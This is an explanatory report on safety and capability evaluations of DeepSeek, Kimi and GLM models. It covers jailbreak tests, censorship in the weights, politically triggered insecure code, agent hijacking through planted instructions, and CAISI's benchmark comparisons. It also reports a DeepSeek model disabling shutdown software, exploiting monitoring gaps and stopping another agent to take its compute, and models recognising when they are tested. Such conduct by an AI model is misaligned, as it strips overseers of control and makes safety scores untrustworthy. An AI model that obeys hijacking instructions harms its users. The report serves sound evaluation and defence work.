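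DeepSeek also sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. Testers can target the app, the API or the weights themselves, and the results can differ greatly.

### The 100% result

The most quoted figure is that R1 could be made to answer all 50 harmful requests in a test that Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published with the University of Pennsylvania on 31 January 2025. The researchers took the requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automatic program found a jailbreak for each one, meaning an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The whole assessment cost less than $50. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test".

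The American models in the test did better, but by very different margins. The program succeeded against a preview version of OpenAI's o1 26% of the time, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, and against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36% of the time, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Futurism reported a 96% success rate against Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell between Claude and Llama.

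The attacks succeeded on all 50 requests (100%) against R1 and on 48 (96%) against Llama. That difference is too small to show that R1 was worse, since a model that gives way 94% of the time would still fail all 50 about once in 20 tries. The test does show that both were much easier to attack than o1 and Claude. It is a poor argument about China in particular, because one of the largest American companies had released weights that were almost as easy to attack. The 100% is the success rate of an attacker with a special program, so it doesn't mean that R1 answers every harmful question somebody types in.

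Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its own results only weakly support this. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning for o1, which was the hardest model to attack, while Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model and did almost as badly as R1. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells a product that uses similar testing methods and it advised companies to use guardrails from outside suppliers.

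### DeepSeek's own figures

The peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, includes safety results that confirm the main point of Cisco's finding. DeepSeek's team wrote 560 questions in Chinese on 28 subjects, from discrimination to drug-making, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample its judgments matched human ones more than 95% of the time.

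| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions (%) | Unsafe answers under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, bare weights | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3, bare weights | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

On plain questions, the bare R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. Under attack it was far worse than anything else in the table.

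R1's safety depends mostly on the filter. On DeepSeek's own service, a program checks each question against a list of keywords and sends suspicious exchanges to V3 for review, so that the service can withdraw unsafe answers. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than o1 or Claude, mostly because the service refused 87.3% of the requests outright. The filter doesn't come with the weights, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the unfiltered model in the first row. DeepSeek advises companies to build a similar filter themselves.

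The table is slightly unfair to R1, which was tested without filters, because the figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models include the effects of any filters those companies use. The comparison is still the relevant one for an open-weight model, because people download the model without filters.

On HarmBench, the collection that Cisco used, R1 on its own scored 35 out of 100 for safety, against 84 for o1. DeepSeek says this is because R1 did poorly on copyright and would write out song lyrics on request. Some of Cisco's 50 successful attacks may therefore have involved lyrics rather than weapons or hacking.

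In its commentary on its own test results, DeepSeek says R1 does "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only with the filter on. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, its second-worst category.

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, yet under attack the bare R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. Two academic studies also found R1 riskier. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe requests, and calls this unsurprising because R1 had little safety training. DeepSeek's account of the training fits that explanation, since the company rewarded harmlessness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well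 and broke down only under attack, and that their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. The two studies probably disagree about direct requests because they used different questions, which is a good reason not to compare percentages across tests.

So Cisco's suspicion about the training has some merit, at least for DeepSeek. But o1 shows that a reasoning model doesn't have to be easy to attack.

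### Anthropic's bioweapons tests

Anthropic ran its own tests of whether DeepSeek's model would give out information on biological weapons, covering only information that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. Amodei said the model had no blocks against giving it out, and he told ChinaTalk that it did the worst of "basically any model we'd ever tested".

This is the most serious charge against DeepSeek's early models, and there is little public evidence for it. Amodei didn't say how many questions the test had, what other models scored, or whether Anthropic used the API or ran the weights itself. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek. But it has its own set of national security tests, so it is better placed than most to notice a gap, and the result fits the pattern in DeepSeek's own table.

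He also said, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but thought they might be later in 2025 or in 2026. How much a missing safeguard matters depends on how much useful information the model can provide, and in early 2025 even a model that would answer any question about pathogens couldn't help a would-be attacker very much. By the time DeepSeek's models could provide more, they also refused plain requests of this kind, though not disguised ones.

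### Censorship in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek's app censors answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a filter on DeepSeek's servers that checks users' questions and the model's answers, and can cut off or overwrite an answer. Many people assumed that this filter was the only censorship and that the downloaded model would answer freely.

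Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran R1 without DeepSeek's app and looked for questions that it censors and other models don't. They needed this comparison because many questions on Chinese subjects also raise ordinary safety concerns. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers collected new questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored.

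R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases, and openly refused in only 2.7%. V3 censored far fewer of the questions, so R1's own training probably introduced much of the censorship. The researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, so the total doesn't measure how often R1 censors in ordinary use.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found much the same pattern through DeepSeek's official API. It put 646 politically sensitive topics to R1, and only 12 led to an error message or an empty reply. The censorship in the other answers was subtler, and a user expecting a blunt refusal could easily miss it. R1 tended to leave out words related to facts, transparency and governance. The authors noted that this fitted Chinese censors' long-standing focus on speech that might lead to collective action.

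Censorship in the weights is hard to remove but not permanent. Outside groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, which reduced political refusals without harming its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues bypassed the censorship in 97.86% of cases without retraining. An American company that knows about the censorship can probably get R1's abilities without its politics.

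### Worse code for groups that Beijing disfavours

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that political subjects could affect R1's work on nonpolitical tasks. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each paired with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank or an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent each combination to R1's bare weights five times, 30,250 requests in all, and had another AI model grade how secure the code was.

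With no description, 19% of R1's code had serious vulnerabilities, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-weight model in the same test. The figure rose to 27.2% for the control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then refused in its answer.

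CrowdStrike's headline was that the risk rises "by up to 50%". This is a relative increase, and the sums behind it are smaller than they sound:

27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points

27.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.43, an increase of 43%

CrowdStrike collected 250 pieces of code for each description (50 tasks, five times each), so the Tibetan control system accounts for roughly 20 extra vulnerable pieces. That is a small number, but chance alone would produce an increase that large for only about one description in a thousand, and CrowdStrike tried 121. The result also fits a pattern, because mentions of other groups that Beijing disfavours made the code worse too. The grading matched a human expert's on 91% of 85 samples.

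CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. Its tentative explanation was that training R1 to follow the party line may have led it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected its code. VentureBeat went well beyond that when it wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules. CrowdStrike profits from concern about security, and it didn't name the Western models it used for comparison, which makes the result harder to check. Still, of all the flaws in R1, this one hurts the customer most directly, and running the model on American servers doesn't fix it.

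### Leaks from the app

The data problems were ordinary engineering failures. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could reach over the internet. It exposed more than a million records, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. Another security company, NowSecure, found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Researchers also extracted the hidden instructions that steer the chatbot, and DeepSeek fixed the flaw after they reported it.

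None of this is evidence about the model. DeepSeek can repair a server or an app in days, and a company that runs the weights itself uses neither. The larger worry about user data is that the Chinese government might obtain it, which depends on law and politics and can't be settled by testing the model.

### Later models: better manners, weak defences

DeepSeek's newer models refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably than its earlier ones. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that V3.2 gave harmful answers to 0.33% of plain requests and 9.60% under attack. But V3.2-Speciale, a variant DeepSeek built for harder reasoning, gave harmful answers to 11.67% of plain requests and 45.33% under attack.

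For *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the safety organisation FAR.AI tested V4 Pro in May 2026 on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. Three simple attacks got it to comply 98 to 100% of the time, with answers almost as competent as normal. One of the attacks, a jailbreak published for V3.2, worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so any filter DeepSeek had there didn't stop the attacks.

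Those figures cover only V4 Pro, but a smaller comparison suggests that DeepSeek is behind some of its Chinese rivals on safety. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro but not on models from Alibaba and Moonshot.

DeepSeek's models can now also act as agents that carry out tasks, and agents can fail in other ways. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the developers of a rival open model, gave four models 194 malicious tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Flash fully refused 58.8% of them, compared with 69.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 71.6% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The developers' own model refused the fewest, 58.2%, so they probably didn't design the test to favour it. In 40 tests of agent hijacking, V4-Flash fully refused only six, the same number as Kimi K3. All four are open models, so CAISI's evaluations are a better guide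 to how DeepSeek compares with closed American models on this.

In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI reported that an update of V4.1-Flash had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that the updated model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Fangcun ran 34 tests and compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test DeepSeek's model violated its instructions by stopping another AI agent to take its computing power. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* similarly reported in May 2026 that leading models had better safeguards against misuse but that there had been no progress on keeping models under control.

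The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms, lowered DeepSeek's grade from a D to an F. But the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also got an F, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu scored higher than xAI and Mistral.

DeepSeek has since taken one step that outsiders had wanted by commissioning a safety assessment of its V4 Pro from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, which published it in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance.

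### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in real use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports on tests by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. The laboratory found that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. In one scenario, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

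*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, counted how often models doing hazardous tasks wrote that they might be in a test. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did so in 255 of 660 episodes (39%), compared with 142 of 2,102 (about 7%) for the other models. A good safety score from a recent DeepSeek model therefore deserves more caution than the same score did in early 2025, although writing that it might be in a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently.

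### Safeguards that anyone can remove

On 24 October 2026, within days of the V4.1-Flash update that Fangcun tested, the American start-up Abliteration AI released a copy of the updated model with weakened safeguards, InternetUA reports. Another developer has done the same with R1. A user with bad intentions can pick one of these copies, so we can infer little from Fangcun's findings on the original about what that person will get. According to FAR.AI, a developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them will keep working.

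This applies to Llama and every other open-weight model, American or Chinese. For these models, a refusal rate measures how the model responds to ordinary or careless users. The danger from determined people depends mostly on what the model can do, and DeepSeek can't change that with refusal training once the weights are released.

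## What did the US government's own evaluations of Chinese models find?

Security companies, rival developers and universities ran most of the early tests of DeepSeek's models. The US government published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025, and within a year it had issued six reports on models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. All six came from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and are the main official evidence on how secure Chinese models are and how far they trail American ones.

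### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its future was uncertain once Trump took office. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to rename the institute and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, the new name was instead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the word "safety".

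In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described this as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is partly right, since the centre still signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. But its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also include assessing "adversary" AI systems, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The same office is therefore supposed to measure American and Chinese models impartially and to help American industry keep its lead.

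Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and publish its evaluations of them. The first came out ten weeks later. (The centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026 Trump started a campaign to call AI "super intelligence", by an executive order that, as Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, reports, had NASA hurrying to change its own documents. CAISI is now CAISSI, but it published all six reports under the older name.)

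### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the upgraded R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI wrote its own censorship test because no standard one existed.

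CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its results therefore describe the model that anyone can download, without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

In December CAISI reprinted many of the capability scores when it added a Moonshot model to the comparison. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved:

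| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
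| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. It led by less than one percentage point in general knowledge and by more than 33 on the hacking puzzles. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* puts the lead of the best American model at "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber work. This is relative to the number DeepSeek's model solved. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks with a lead of 12 percentage points.

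CAISI scored R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported. On the GPQA science questions, CAISI's score of 72.6% is close to DeepSeek's 71.5%. A model only has to give a single answer to each GPQA question, whereas on SWE-bench it has to work as an agent, and its score depends on the software around it and how much text it may generate. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' for this reason. It gave all the models the same kind of set-up, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single score.

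### What Lutnick said about it

Lutnick said in NIST's announcement, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." This is a fair description of GPT-5 against V3.1 on cyber tasks but a poor one of the other results, since V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss on six. Someone who wanted an open-weight model in September 2025 and didn't need it for hacking would often have done better with DeepSeek's than with OpenAI's.

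Some press coverage overstated the evaluation's results. Tom's Hardware reported that the American models had won every test, but NIST said that the best American model had won "almost every" one.

Lutnick also said that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. The security results give some support to the narrower claim that relying on DeepSeek is dangerous, because they concern flaws that would hurt a customer. The capability results don't support that claim, since a model isn't dangerous to rely on just because a better one exists.

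### The disputed cost comparison

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", which surprised people who remembered R1's price. The finding rests on one pair. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. (MeriTalk turned this round and wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents where V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs about 54% more.)

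CAISI wanted to know the cost of completing a task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. The comparison needs two models of similar ability, because otherwise the cheaper one may be doing worse work. GPT-5-mini was close enough in ability to DeepSeek's model, but GPT-5 would not have been.

The choice is defensible, but the headline was broader than the evidence. At OpenAI's and DeepSeek's list prices, one small American model was better value than DeepSeek's best. Customers who run open weights on their own machines pay for hardware and electricity instead, so they may reach a different conclusion.

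The finding also didn't hold when CAISI repeated the exercise with V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI explained its choice of American model more fully this time. It excluded every model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It counted costs only for tasks that both models solved.

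GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million tokens of new input, compared with $1.74 for V4, but $4.50 per million tokens of output, compared with $3.48 for V4. Which model is cheaper depends on how many input and output tokens each uses in a given task, so a task-by-task count was necessary.

### Hijacked agents, jailbreaks and Party talking points

CAISI tested for agent hijacking with AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent does office work while an attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to read. CAISI had earlier fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added attacks that aim to run malicious code, steal a database or send phishing emails automatically.

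Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. The ratio doesn't show how often either group was hijacked, but the American rate can't have been higher than about 8%, because DeepSeek's can't exceed 100%.

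CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The R1-0528 result is consistent with DeepSeek's own tests of the bare R1, although those used different questions and jailbreaks.

The third weakness was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did on a set of politically sensitive questions. CAISI refined this test for its December report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, measuring in four languages the share of the Party's talking points that a model agreed with when asked about a subject. CAISI found that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and that Kimi matched it in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of the talking points. Kimi agreed with only 7% in English and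 even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

The risk therefore depends heavily on the user's language. An American company using Kimi in English would seldom encounter the Party's views, but a Chinese-speaking user in Singapore or California would encounter them often. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### The case against the report

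The harshest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with the safety restrictions removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He correctly pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and NIST did not claim any in its announcement.

Hartford's main complaint was that CAISI had blurred the risks of DeepSeek's app with those of the downloaded weights, which send no data to China. That is a fair point about spying, but running the weights locally doesn't prevent hijacking. If a company runs an R1-0528 agent on its own servers, a stranger's email can still get the agent to send out the company's passwords. CAISI tested the downloaded weights, so its security findings apply to people who run the model themselves, whom Hartford considered safe.

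He also asked why CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, which he thought would have shown that open models generally have weaker safeguards. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open model that CAISI did test, but his suspicion has some support. CAISI left out Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which had failed Cisco's jailbreak test almost as often as R1 did. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had also left out Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and had a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. CAISI's results show that DeepSeek was much less secure than models from two of the most careful American developers, but not that it was less secure than the typical American model.

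Hartford said that CAISI also did not test whether American models repeat American propaganda. This isn't surprising, because the Commerce Department had asked for an assessment of foreign influence, but it means that "four times as many" describes only one kind of bias.

Lutnick's statement gave the findings a political framing, crediting Trump and referring to "adversary AI". The researchers were more careful, describing their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The results also include Opus 4 and gpt-oss losing to V3.1, which suggests the office wasn't trying to flatter American industry.

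Hartford's last objection was to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check or reproduce. CAISI uses them because public questions leak into training data. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers, or something close to them. The 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro is the best evidence that this leakage matters.

### Two months behind or eight?

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when V4 came out. CAISI found it on par with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia chips rented in the cloud, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test to check that it had set the model up properly.

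The difference comes mostly from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard hacking puzzles) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and doctoral science) | 72% | 74% |
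| GPQA-Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94% | 96% |

V4 was close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the last six, and far behind on the first three. CAISI keeps PortBench secret, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used are also unpublished, though a few other organisations may have seen them. V4 could show this pattern because DeepSeek trained it with public tests in mind, or because it is worse at long agent tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI doesn't decide between the two explanations. In either case, DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks made V4 look better than it was. CAISI says it committed to its own set before seeing any results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail.

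### How the scale works

CAISI combined the results into a single score for each model with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once, from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance *p* that the model solves the task is

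*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. Under this formula, they equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels out the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the gap in ability. The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which every 200 points multiply the odds by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

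1260 − 800 = 460 points

460 ÷ 200 = 2.3

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

On any given task, then, GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4's odds of success. (Three is a rounded number. CAISI's later reports describe the same scale as tenfold odds for every 400 points, which gives 14.) Twelve times the odds is a very different thing from twelve times the chance:

| V4's chance of solving a task | V4's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
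|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 112 | 99% |

The gap matters most on tasks that V4 usually fails. A user would hardly notice it on tasks that V4 nearly always solves, which is one reason people who try both models on everyday questions may find them equally good.

CAISI chose this version of the formula because it is simple and predicts results well. Its weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, which averages over the different strengths of models from different companies. GPT-5.5 and V4 tied at 96% on one of the mathematics competitions, where a twelvefold advantage should have let GPT-5.5 answer almost every question correctly. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 led by 78% to 44%.

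### How points become months

CAISI plotted each country's best released models by score and release date, and drew a straight line through each set of points. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Epoch AI had found an average gap of seven months using a different index, which makes CAISI's estimate more credible.

The estimate still depends on which tests go into the score. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks within each subject equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one new benchmark each, so the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for a fifth of V4's results, and PortBench for a tenth. Together, the three tests on which V4 was clearly behind Opus 4.6 made up half of the total. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could fairly say that V4 was less than eight months behind.

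CAISI's next report gives an idea of how much this matters. In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model about six months behind, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025. But on seven of the eight benchmarks that GLM-5.2 shared with V4 Pro, the two scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles, by 39% to an estimated 32%. CAISI had also stopped testing abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly.

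Two models with similar scores were rated level with American models released four months apart. Some of that difference is real, because GLM-5.2 was better at cyber tasks, but some of it probably comes from the change in the tests. The drop in the American lead from eight months to six therefore doesn't prove that China was catching up, and it would be unwise to base policy on a lead of exactly eight months.

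The eight-month lead also refers to models that the public can use, so it probably understates the gap between the best American and Chinese AI. American companies hold back some of their strongest systems, and Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.8, which anybody could use, scored 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

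### Which reports tested security

The first evaluation covered capability, cost, security and censorship together. None of those that followed did, as the five reports up to July 2026 show:

| Report | Capability | Cost | Agent hijacking | Refusal of harmful requests | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
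| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Cyber only | No | No | Cyber only | No |

The official report on V4, DeepSeek's most important model since R1, did not cover security, even though Lutnick had called reliance on such models dangerous seven months earlier. Anyone deciding whether to use V4 would have wanted to know whether it was still easy to hijack. CAISI partly filled this gap two months later, when it used V4 as a comparison model for GLM-5.2.

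### GLM-5.2 and the limits of a national label

After the first report, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert". GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that a Chinese model need not be easier to subvert.

CAISI had by then built a private hijacking test, HijackEval, in which a model works as an agent in a simulated office and CAISI plants attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. For each type of attack, CAISI first tried 31 publicly known methods on a practice set, then used the most successful one in the real test, as a competent attacker would. None of the public methods hijacked GLM-5.2.

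CAISI then used a program that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second experiment covered only one kind of malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. This is a much better result than the twelvefold gap of September 2025, although the tests were different and the figures aren't comparable.

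GLM-5.2's record on harmful requests was mixed. CAISI wrote 30 obviously malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried them with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and when a jailbreak worked, its answers were often less detailed than before. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models.

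CAISI tested the closed models with their companies' extra filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how people would use each of them. This difference favours the closed models. CAISI also warned that its figures for open-weight models are a lower limit on the danger, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

These results are relevant to the trust claim. Zhipu seems to have made progress against hijacking, which hurts its own customers, but did much less to stop its models from helping people build exploits, which hurts others. One would expect this if market pressure were the main cause.

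### The cyber reports

By mid-2026 CAISI was concentrating on models' ability to attack computer systems. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) a week after the model's release and before its weights were public. Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got most of the way. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while two American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

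The gap was wider in building exploits. On ExploitBench, the best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. Kimi K3 never achieved it, although its safeguards didn't block its attempts.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 allowed the institutes to run only a few of their tests, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately left open. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once given a way in.

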